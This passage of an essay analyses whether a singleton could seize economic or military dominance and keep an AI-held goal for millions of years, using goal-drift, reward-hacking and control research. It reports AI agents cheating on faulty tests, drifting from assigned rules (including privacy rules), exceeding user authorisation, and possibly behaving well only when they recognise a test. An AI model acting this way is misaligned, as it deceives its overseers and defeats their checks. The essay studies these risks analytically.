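But no country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, already knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. That would be a disaster today, but an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months. The leader could instead reduce its trade gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

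Davidson considers copying the most serious obstacle. A leader has to invent each technology, while everyone else can buy it, steal it or reverse-engineer it. The Chinese company behind DeepSeek-R1, for instance, built on training techniques from American companies. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. An American AI would make a lot of money by teaching German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block some of its own companies' most profitable sales.

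Davidson concludes tentatively that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block copying. A small group that had seized power in a coup might make that effort. The United States and its allies might also do so, if they extended their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thinks this makes outgrowing the world sound too hard. Once AIs do all the sensitive research, foreign spies have no human employees to recruit, and a developer with better AI can also defend itself better against hacking. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone, given a head start of years or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo. This answers the worry about leaks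 well, but it doesn't address the robots in Germany. And if AI research ran out of easy improvements while new factories still took years to build, lagging countries would have time to catch up.

People might also hesitate to form a bloc because the winners could later turn on each other. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the winners could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that if the winner is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away.

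A country might make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it would have to be captured elsewhere. Suppose a country had 90% of world output because its technology was better. Others would catch up once technology reached its limits, but if the country had already claimed 90% of the solar system, it would still have that. It is much less clear that a country with 60% of output could claim more than 60% of the solar system, especially if other countries saw what was happening.

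### Military power

Great wealth may not be enough to control everyone. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. Similarly, Assadi suggests that a coalition with 5% of world output could put considerable pressure on one with 95%. Davidson deliberately leaves military responses out of his analysis, so the leader he describes might own nearly everything and still not be a singleton, because it might be unable to disarm a poor country with a few submarines.

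A shift from defence to offence could remove this problem. If one nuclear power learned to block missiles and nobody else did, it might be able to conquer the world without being unusually rich. If every country could block missiles, nuclear deterrence would disappear, and the country with the best conventional forces might win. The more technology favours defence, the larger the economic lead a conqueror would need.

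Bostrom thinks a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could make a singleton plausible, because the leader could stop others from catching up in the technologies that mattered for its security. He also warns that trying to create a singleton by force while opponents still have significant power could be dangerous and cause heavy losses. A leader would therefore have reason to wait until its advantage was overwhelming, and its rivals would have reason to act before then.

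### Could one AI developer pull far ahead?

At the end of 2026, no developer has an obviously decisive lead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier. The best models with downloadable weights are Chinese and some months behind. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so outsiders can't measure the gaps exactly.

AI laboratories' competitive positions have changed quickly. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis declared in *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and that its odds of matching the best models again had "dropped to zero". Google then launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November and was soon among the leaders again.

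A lead might last much longer if AI sped up the work of building better AI. Google's own evidence on this is mixed. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, though AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. But according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. By this he meant AI systems helping researchers to design, train and debug their successors.

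These two statements are compatible. AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions. Speeding up one part of a job also has a limited effect on the whole. If coding took 40% of the time needed to develop a model and AI reduced that to nothing, development would be only about 1.7 times as fast. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that AI agents now control some of the laboratory's computing power and run experiments for the next Gemini model. Even so, Kavukcuoglu thinks full recursive self-improvement is still far away. The October finding deserves more weight than the November interview because it comes from a formal assessment of the pace of research, but newer models could make it out of date within a few months.

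Outsiders know less about Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a small example of a leader trying to prevent copying, as Davidson's scenario requires. It also means the public might not be able to tell if one company started to pull away.

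In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues report on a workshop about automating AI research. Some experts expect full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see AI research tools as a mundane extension of the software researchers already use.

Even a company with a clear lead in AI would be far from ruling the world. Davidson estimates that the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion of robots and factories would have to double them nine times to overtake that, which would take nine months at one doubling a month. He originally expected them to double about once a year soon after AGI, though he now thinks faster growth is more plausible if rapid software progress comes first. The company's own government would also have strong reason to intervene before the company overtook the rest of the world.

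A lead of a few months matters more when everyone is growing faster. If two developers both double their capacity every year, the one that is six months ahead has about 1.4 times as much as the other. If they both double it every month, the same lead gives 64 times as much. A close race in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that the race would stay close if growth sped up.

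## Could a singleton keep its goal for millions of years?

An institution with a 1% chance of losing its goal each year has an even chance of keeping it for 69 years. If the yearly chance of losing it is always p, the probability of keeping it for T years is

(1 − p)^T ≈ e^(−pT)

For a singleton to have an even chance of keeping its goal for a million years, its annual risk of losing the goal must be about 7 in 10 million, if that risk is constant. An even chance of keeping it for a billion years requires a risk a thousand times smaller. With any constant risk above zero, the singleton will eventually lose the goal, because the probability of keeping it falls towards zero over time.

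In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that the collapse of past regimes is weak evidence about how long a singleton run by AGI could keep its goal. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century. States have fallen to foreign invaders, changed course when their leaders died, adapted to technologies that favoured new values, and lost the support of their own soldiers. A singleton would have no foreign rivals, at least until it met aliens, and AI soldiers and officials that shared its goal would not die of old age or rebel.

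Abolishing death might not do much by itself to keep goals stable. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. Their case therefore depends mostly on building AI systems that keep the same goals. They claim that an institution that already dominates the world could do this, but they don't predict that anyone will.

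### Storing the goal

Writing is a poor way to preserve a goal, because new situations come up that the writers never considered. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of genetic engineering. Finnveden and his co-authors propose storing a whole mind instead, such as an upload of one of the institution's founders, or an AI that had discussed difficult cases with the founders at length. The institution could then run the stored mind and ask it about each new case.

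A digital mind is a long string of ones and zeros, so the next problem is to stop the digits from changing. Suppose each stored bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. A single unprotected bit would then have only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without flipping. If a computer kept three copies of every bit and reset them all to the majority value once a day, a petabyte of data (8 million billion bits) would still pick up about two million errors over the billion years. With five copies, the chance of any errors in the petabyte would be about 1 in 10,000.

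More efficient codes can do the same job with less storage. Correcting errors during a calculation also takes little extra computation. The computer splits the calculation into parts, runs each part on several pieces of hardware, and passes on the most common answer for each. A calculation that would normally take w operations then takes a number proportional to w log w. The extra factor, log w, grows very slowly, only doubling when w rises from 10^15 to 10^30.

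These methods assume that errors happen independently. An earthquake that destroyed the computer would destroy all five copies of every bit at once, so the institution would also keep copies of the mind in many places and replace any that were lost. It would have to do the same for the factories, power stations and AI systems it needed to rebuild itself. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then wipe it out.

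Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation this century. That is one in a million a year, slightly above the limit of 7 in 10 million. A singleton exposed only to this risk would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. An AI civilisation should be much safer than humans, however. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people mainly by filling the air with dust and killing crops, which machines running on nuclear power wouldn't need.

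The paper treats this part of its argument as solid, and it seems to be. But error correction only guarantees that a program runs as written. If the program is a mind that learns, its goals can still change without any bit errors.

### Keeping the AIs loyal

An AI running a world would need to learn, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that learning might change its goals. They suggest several ways an institution could keep its goal even if individual AIs sometimes lose theirs.

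The simplest safeguard is to reset the AIs. An AI that controls traffic or repairs power stations doesn't need to remember last year, so the institution can regularly restore it to a state it has already tested. For an important decision, the institution can start a fresh copy of the original mind, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for its judgement. Since this briefing could be slanted, the institution might brief several copies differently and let them argue.

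The philosopher William MacAskill applies this idea to a constitution in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his scenario, a dominant power trains an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, stores copies of it in several places, and gives it control of the police and army. As the working AIs learn and change, the power restores the original from storage to check them. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, two framers of the US Constitution, and asking them what they meant.

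Some jobs need a long memory. A researcher may have to think about a problem for years, which could change what the researcher wants. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that copies of the researcher that have spent much less time on the problem should approve every new design. These supervisors might not fully understand a design, but they could block any that looked catastrophic.

The institution could also test its AIs' loyalty by putting them in simulated crises, including ones where an AI would gain from betrayal. An AI that recognised the simulation could behave well until the real crisis came. The authors reply that the testers would usually be at least as clever as the AI they were testing, so they could find and remove the clues that would reveal a test. This should work less well when the AI is cleverer than any the institution already has. The authors suggest making each new model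 only slightly more capable than the last and having several older ones check it.

Testers cannot fake some situations. For example, an AI might resolve to rebel only when someone shows it the factors of a particular enormous number. Anyone can check such factors by multiplying them, but the testers could not find them to stage the test. Since tests cannot cover such situations, the institution would have to supervise the AI whenever it saw something unprecedented, or read its intentions directly from its internal computations. Nobody can yet read intentions reliably for a whole AI system, though the authors think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it eventually could. Current models often suspect they are being tested, which weakens loyalty tests because good behaviour may not carry over to real situations.

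Finally, the institution can put decisions to a vote among many AIs with slightly different backgrounds. If each one independently makes the wrong decision with probability 0.01, the chance that at least two out of three are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 3 in 10,000. With five voters the chance that a majority is wrong is about 1 in 100,000, and with seven it is about 3 in 10 million. So if the institution made one decision a year on which its goal depended, seven rather fallible voters would give it better than an even chance of keeping that goal for a million years.

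### Learning and goals

If an AI's goal sat in a separate file, the institution could protect that file with error correction and let the rest of the AI learn freely. But human values seem to be spread across the same habits, intuitions and ways of thinking that hold what people know about the world. If AGI is built in the same way, nobody could update its knowledge without risking a change to its goal.

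Researchers have started to measure something similar in language models. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund and gave each the goal of either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. News stories and emails from the fund's staff and investors then pushed the model towards the other goal, without ordering it to switch. The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget that the model invested in stocks matching its assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure.

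All four models drifted. When the instructions only stated that the goal was profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. Adding that profit was the model's "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably. With this addition, the best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting.

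A second test bears on Land's claim that final values begin as instrumental ones. Arike and colleagues told the models to pursue one goal temporarily, as a step towards the other, and then to switch back. For instance, a model might make money first so that it could cut emissions later. The longer a model had spent on the temporary goal, the more it tended to stick to it afterwards. The researchers found evidence that this happened because the models became more likely to continue whatever pattern they found in the record of past actions as it grew longer. If so, the instrumental goal need not have turned into a final one.

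In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with newer models, released in 2025, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and some that seemed to identify the right goal still failed to pursue it properly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, where the older model had first spent 32 steps on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

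A singleton would face this kind of handover constantly. A freshly reset AI has to learn what has happened, and if it learns this from the records of an AI that has drifted, it may drift too. The institution therefore has to protect the information given to the new AI as well as the AI itself.

Drift can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding models a series of 12 tasks and a rule to follow throughout. In one experiment the rule was to put speed ahead of security, but comments in the code contained arguments for security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in all ten runs. When the rule was to put security first and the comments contained arguments for speed, it hardly drifted. The other two models seldom broke either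 rule, though Haiku 4.5 drifted in similar tests that set privacy or security against something else.

This is partly encouraging for goal preservation, because the models were abandoning an instruction in favour of values that their training had probably given them. If a singleton trained its goal deeply into its AIs, they might drift back towards it. But training doesn't always outweigh pressure. One of the models, Grok Code Fast 1, repeatedly broke a rule that protected users' privacy when it was under pressure from similar comments.

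None of these experiments can measure the yearly risk for a singleton. They measure how well a model follows an instruction during one long task, while its network stays fixed. They are also far too small. If a system passes 300 independent trials without failing, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%. To show that the yearly risk was below 7 in 10 million, the institution would need more than four million trial years without a failure. It could run that many copies for a year each, but that would reveal little about changes that take a thousand years to appear.

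### What counts as drift?

Supervisors can correct drift only if they recognise it. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions a case that seems especially difficult, in which the concepts that define a goal change meaning. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips may one day have to decide whether a loop of carbon atoms too small to hold any paper counts as a paperclip. An AI whose goal is to make humans happy will have to decide whether uploads are human. Either AI could change its behaviour completely while sincerely believing that its goal had stayed the same.

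*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) draws a similar distinction in today's AI agents. In "commitment drift", the goal disappears from what the agent is working with. In "binding drift", the goal is still there, but the agent loses track of which object the goal refers to. Each needs a different repair, and reminding an agent of its goal won't help if it has attached the words to the wrong object.

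Consulting the original mind would help with some of these cases, but it might never have had an opinion about microscopic carbon loops. Its answer might then depend on how someone explained the question. If five copies were briefed differently and disagreed, a vote would settle what the institution did next, but it would be odd to say that the winning answer had been part of the goal all along.

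There is still no agreed way to tell drift from sensible adaptation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) gives the example of a military AI that changes its priorities, either because it is responding properly to new intelligence or because it misunderstood what its commanders wanted. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that drift is hard to catch in progress because it builds up from actions that each look reasonable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend a supervisor with little context because it has had less chance to drift itself, but such a supervisor may be the least able to notice gradual drift in others.

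### Errors that every copy shares

The calculation for majority votes assumed that each voter errs independently. Suppose instead that one case in a thousand contains an argument or a trick that misleads every copy of the mind. A majority vote will then be wrong about once in a thousand cases, whether there are five voters or five thousand. For five voters, that is 100 times as often as before.

Some evidence suggests that AI errors are shared in this way. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether AI agents do only what their users have authorised, and runs each task four times. For the three models that overstepped most often, tasks that led to overstepping in at least one run did so in about 83% to 86% of runs on average. On such tasks, voting among several runs of the same model would usually confirm the mistake.

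Copies can also influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on how cheating spreads. Most of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a problem they could not solve properly. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating.

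Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams, where each could read a record showing what code its teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

At the higher of these rates, a majority vote would not protect against cheating. If five agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, a majority would cheat about 0.3% of the time. If each had a 94% chance, a majority would cheat 99.8% of the time. The agents' weights (the numbers that training sets in a neural network) and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases, so copying the weights perfectly did not prevent the change.

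Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, cheated too. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted a single cheat in each network. These networks had no labels. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating was at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%.

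Finnveden and colleagues list social pressure among the causes of change in human values, and suggest that developers who understood how an AI's goals formed could reduce or remove such causes. Vaid's agents show that what their colleagues do can still sway current models. But the agents were cheating on a programming test, which is very different from giving up a final goal, and they may only have learned from the record that there was a way to pass.

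The same experiments also offer some support for resets. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

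The choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. This suggests using several kinds of AI as voters, since they are less likely to share a weakness. But different kinds of AI are also more likely to have different goals, which copying a single mind was meant to avoid. Keeping the voters apart until they have voted is probably safer, but it can't protect against an argument that would persuade each of them separately.

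### Stopping progress

If some ideas reliably change an AI's goal, a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its AIs from encountering them. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an extreme version in which the institution forbids any reasoning that might lead to goal drift, which halts philosophy. An even more extreme institution would also stop technological and social progress. Its AIs would have little left to learn, and the original mind would rarely face a question it couldn't answer.

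If the founders made a moral mistake, an institution that stopped doing philosophy would never discover it. Finnveden and his co-authors also admit that institutions that do allow ambitious philosophy might all end up behaving in much the same way, perhaps because there are moral facts to discover. In that case, only institutions that refused to think about certain questions could preserve a wide variety of goals. They hope that such institutions would be uncommon.

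Stopping technological development limits how long the institution can survive. The ageing sun will kill all complex life on Earth in 1 to 2 billion years and will probably swallow the planet in 7 to 8 billion, and an institution that stopped too early would be unable to leave. It might also regret the decision much sooner, if it needed something it had not yet invented.

The institution would have to enforce the ban on everyone else too. The authors consider assigning an AI to watch every person who doesn't share the institution's goal, though they doubt this would be necessary. In 2022, renting as much computing power as a human brain probably uses cost about $10 an hour, or nearly $90,000 a year for each person watched. They expect the price to fall a great deal and the world to become much richer, so they don't regard the cost as a serious obstacle, though people who dislike being watched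 might strongly object to the surveillance itself.

The authors are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could be kept stable for millions of years, because that is short enough for stagnation to work. They are less sure about trillions of years. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and say the arguments support a probability of at least 20%. They concede that they have no argument that rules out every possible source of drift. Total stagnation would prevent most changes of mind, but a society that had stopped thinking could achieve few of the goals that people want to protect from competition.

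### A risk that falls

A singleton would not need all of these safeguards at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its position for only 10 years. It spends those years working out how to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 years to prepare for the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A government is much more likely to keep its goal if the yearly risk of losing it falls over time than if the risk stays constant. If each period is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods cover a million years, and a government with a 10% chance of losing its goal in each period would have a 17% chance of keeping it throughout. If it also halved the risk each period, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, its chance of keeping the goal for ever would be about 81%. That chance can stay above zero only because the yearly risk keeps falling towards zero.

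MacAskill gives some reasons to expect the risk to fall. Inventions have often upset the existing order, but a civilisation may eventually reach "technological maturity", when it has discovered nearly everything useful. Rulers who don't age can keep their positions, and those who can design the next generation can make sure it agrees with them. People may also be able to edit their own desires. A believer could choose to want to obey a religious teacher and also to want to keep that desire, and would then have little reason ever to undo the change.

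He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops with the ball in one slot. The comparison shows that past turmoil doesn't guarantee future turmoil, but it gives no reason to think that every kind of risk will fall. Practice should improve supervision and testing, yet a flaw that all the copies share and no test reveals might be just as dangerous in the thousandth century as in the first. If any such risk stays constant, even at one in a million a year, it will eventually outweigh the risks that fall.

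The rulers might also not want to keep everything as it is. In Cold Takes' *Weak Point in Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky treats the search for improvement as a separate cause of social change, one that some dictators would gladly do without. A singleton could preserve a procedure instead of a result. For example, it could protect democratic elections from every threat except a decision by the voters. Its policies might then change completely over a million years while the AIs guarding the elections kept the same goal.

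*Until the Stars Burn Out* argues that if a singleton maintains some state of the world only as a means to an end, it should become more willing to abandon that state as it gets cleverer and finds better means. For example, humans might end factory farming because they invented a cheaper way to make meat, without any change in their values.

### Breaking a lock-in on purpose

Formation Research, which studies the risks of lock-in, agrees that digital minds could preserve values almost perfectly and regards this as a danger. Its example is North Korea, which has tried to keep its ideology intact through successive leaders, even though they have differed in personality, health and competence. A digital dictator would not vary in this way. Formation Research therefore proposes ways to make digital minds less stable, such as adding random noise to their weights, forcing them to restart at regular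 intervals, or building them to wear out.

These proposals question whether long-lasting goals are desirable but don't dispute that they are feasible. They also work only if someone other than the digital mind controls its design. Formation Research acknowledges that a mind able to modify its own architecture could defeat a built-in restart, and says it has roughly human-level systems in mind. Noise makes an AI worse at everything, including the things people want it to do well, and error correction is designed to remove it.

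Restarts could even help the AI keep its goals. A restart would interrupt the AI's control for a while, which might give its opponents a chance to act. But if nobody did, the AI would come back with an earlier version of its goals, and regular resets of this kind are one of the main methods Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend for keeping a goal the same.

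## Would selection return within a singleton, among its colonies or from outside?

A singleton can stop anyone from raising a rival army, but its departments may still compete for larger budgets, and it has to copy and replace its AIs. If the AIs have slightly different goals, and those that favour their own department tend to end up with more copies, selection can act inside the singleton even without an outside threat.

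### Selection at several levels

Suppose two firms each run 100 AI workers that copy themselves. Some are empire-builders, which put their department's growth ahead of the firm's. Within each firm, the empire-builders multiply 10% faster than the ordinary workers, but their quarrels slow everyone down, so the firm with more of them grows more slowly. In one round, the ordinary workers multiply by 1.8 in firm A and by 1.2 in firm B.

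| | Empire-builders at the start | Empire-builders after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 20 of 100 (20%) | 39.6 of 183.6 (21.6%) |
| Firm B | 80 of 100 (80%) | 105.6 of 129.6 (81.5%) |
| Both firms | 100 of 200 (50%) | 145.2 of 313.2 (46.4%) |

The empire-builders' share rises in each firm and falls overall, because firm A outgrows firm B. The Price equation can separate the two effects:

change in average z = selection between groups + selection within groups

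Here z is 1 for an empire-builder and 0 for anyone else. Selection between the firms lowers the empire-builders' share by about 5 percentage points, and selection within the firms raises it by about 1.5.

If firm A were the only firm in the world, selection between groups would vanish, leaving only selection within the firm. With the same 10% advantage in every round, empire-builders would go from 20% of the workers to 97% in 50 rounds. Eliminating a singleton's rivals therefore also removes a check on disloyalty inside it.

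Cancer works the same way. A human body has about 30 trillion cells, nearly all with the same genes as the fertilised egg they came from. If a mutation makes one cell divide faster than its neighbours, its descendants inherit the mutation and multiply, and further mutations among them can help the tumour spread. The fastest-dividing cells keep outgrowing the others until the body dies, and then they almost always die too.

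Animals that suppress cancer leave more offspring, so they have evolved several defences. Cells repair their DNA, badly damaged cells self-destruct, most cells can divide only a limited number of times, and the immune system destroys some tumours. Elephants have about 20 copies of a tumour-suppressing gene, while humans have one, and elephants get less cancer than their size would suggest.

A singleton could imitate these defences, but it couldn't acquire them as elephants did, because there is no population of singletons in which the badly defended ones die out. It would have to design the defences well from the start or learn from failures small enough to survive. One advantage it has over a body is that it can decide exactly which of its parts reproduce. If every worker were a fresh copy of an approved original, and nothing that a worker learned or came to want passed to its replacement,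 selection could not act on the workers' goals, however much they varied, because those goals would not be inherited.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Competition might itself produce groups that suppress selection among their members. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that this would happen among uploads. A superorganism here is a group of related uploads, each willing to be deleted for the sake of their shared aims.

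Much of the advantage comes from being able to delete workers who don't object. People do far better work when rested and interested than on average. A superorganism could save an upload at its best moment, start a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The superorganism could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Uploads that cared about their own survival would rather escape than be deleted. Once competition had pushed wages down to the cost of running the hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else.

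Some people already hold views that would let them accept deletion. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others, knowing that another copy would take over their projects, might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death.

Such frequent resets also prevent drift. A government could staff its army, civil service and police this way, with as many as one police officer for every other resident. Rival governments could form joint inspection teams with copies from each side, and eventually merge into a singleton.

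Shulman concludes that superorganisms make a singleton easier to form, which lowers the risk from unrestrained competition and raises the risk of a singleton with terrible values. He also warns that selection might give uploads quite inhuman values before they form one.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) that maintaining shared values on a large scale takes a lot of resources. Values are better integrated within one brain than within a family or a species, and better within a team or firm than within a nation. If sharing values took few resources and brought huge gains, evolution and human history should both have produced much larger loyal groups than they have.

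His explanation is that a large system may not be able to store its values in a small file and copy them into all its parts. As the parts adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting every divergence could take a lot of resources. Shulman's remedy of making only brief copies of one upload limits specialization. An upload that spends years on plumbing and another that spends years on tax law may have no way to merge what they have learned into one mind, and the best all-rounder may be much worse at either job than the specialist.

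Hanson also thinks property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the gains that Shulman attributes to shared values. For example, an upload could agree before being copied that its copy would start with certain resources and stop running when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Hanson expects organisations of uploads to be somewhat larger than today's, but sees no reason for them to grow to the size of a civilisation.

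Most of this is about whether superorganisms would win in a competitive market. A singleton that had already won could tolerate mediocre plumbers, because no competitor with better ones could replace it. The point about local adaptation is harder for a singleton to avoid, because even without rivals, its plumbers and tax lawyers learn different things.

A commenter on Hanson's post adds that it matters which values the copies share. If every upload believed that the individual comes first, they would still compete despite sharing that belief. A million copies of an ambitious founder might all compete for the founder's job. To avoid this, the copies have to want the same outcome, such as more paperclips in total, instead of each wanting power for itself.

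### Do large organisations decay?

Elsewhere, Hanson has argued that large organisations decay as they age. They accumulate rules and habits that suited earlier conditions and come to depend on one another, so changing any of them gets harder. Eventually a younger competitor takes over, but a world government would have no such competitor.

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes corporations and living things as systems with two levels. The outer level, such as bankruptcy or death, is a slow, wasteful test of what really matters. The inner level, such as planning, learns much faster but may optimize for the wrong thing. A firm's managers can deceive themselves for years about the quality of its products, but customers eventually stop buying them, a check that a singleton's managers would not face.

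An organisation can become less competent without changing its goal. A paperclip maker whose factories break down more often every century still wants paperclips. But it could become too incompetent to police itself and break into rival parts, among which selection would resume. The firms and empires that decayed in the past had no backups, whereas a singleton could rebuild each department from its original design every hundred years. It could also run two departments side by side and close the one that made fewer paperclips. This would deliberately remove less competent departments, as bankruptcy removes firms, but it would also reward a department that was good at fooling the auditors.

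### Selection during training

A singleton starts a new selection process each time it trains a new AI, even if it has no rivals. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) describes natural selection and reinforcement learning with similar equations.

Training can also spread traits that nobody meant to encourage, as in the toy experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 3 December 2026) offers a way to measure the pressures that make such traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that.

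An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, illustrates this with a toy model. An AI can solve each task either with a skill specific to that task or by reasoning about how the grader will score it. Practising a specific skill helps mainly with similar tasks, whereas practising reasoning about the grader may help with nearly all of them. With only one task, the specific skill can win if the AI learns it quickly enough. As the variety of tasks increases, the AI can practise reasoning about the grader on all of them, so this approach can take over even if it was rare at the start, although the rarer it was, the more variety this takes.

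The result depends on reward-seeking giving some advantage on average and carrying over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. The post also makes assumptions it calls unrealistic, such as that getting better at one approach never helps with the other. But it notes that the same reasoning could apply to seeking power as a means to an end, if that helped with enough tasks. This would give Land's prediction some support even in a world without rivals. Wanting more resources helps with many more jobs than wanting paperclips does, so a singleton that trained its successors on everything from mining to law might produce expanders by accident.

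The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run and taught each one that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Both results could be right, since the toy model predicts that the outcome depends on how varied the tasks are and how common reward-seeking was beforehand.

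### Colonies too far away to command

A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a singleton that spread across the galaxy could not govern its colonies by sending them orders. If a colony rebelled, it might have tens of thousands of years to build before news reached the capital.

Hanson's model of the race for empty space assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, which is plausible given the distances involved. Assadi compares colonists' goals to the feet of whales' ancestors, which disappeared once they stopped being useful. A goal that didn't help colonists reproduce might disappear too. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* mentions the related danger that many independent groups might set off in different directions and make global coordination permanently impossible. Finnveden and his co-authors also accept that one could reasonably argue that life will spread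 through the stars and evolve towards maximal reproductive fitness, although they think other futures are feasible.

Colonies sent out by a single institution need not be independent in this sense. Each could keep a copy of the original mind that Finnveden and colleagues propose storing, and consult it instead of waiting 200,000 years for an answer. Colonies with the same goal and the same judgement can act consistently without communicating, as two copies of a simple chess program choose the same move in the same position.

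The singleton would have to copy its goal extremely reliably, because one altered colony might be enough to restart selection. Suppose it founds ten billion colonies, and each founding has a one in a million chance of changing the goal. About 10,000 colonies would then have altered goals. Most of these changes might be harmless to everyone else, since a colony that came to prefer staples to paperclips would spread no faster. But a colony whose new goal made it expand faster could take a large part of the galaxy if it had empty space to expand into. For an even chance that all ten billion foundings preserve the goal, the error rate would have to be about 7 in 100 billion.

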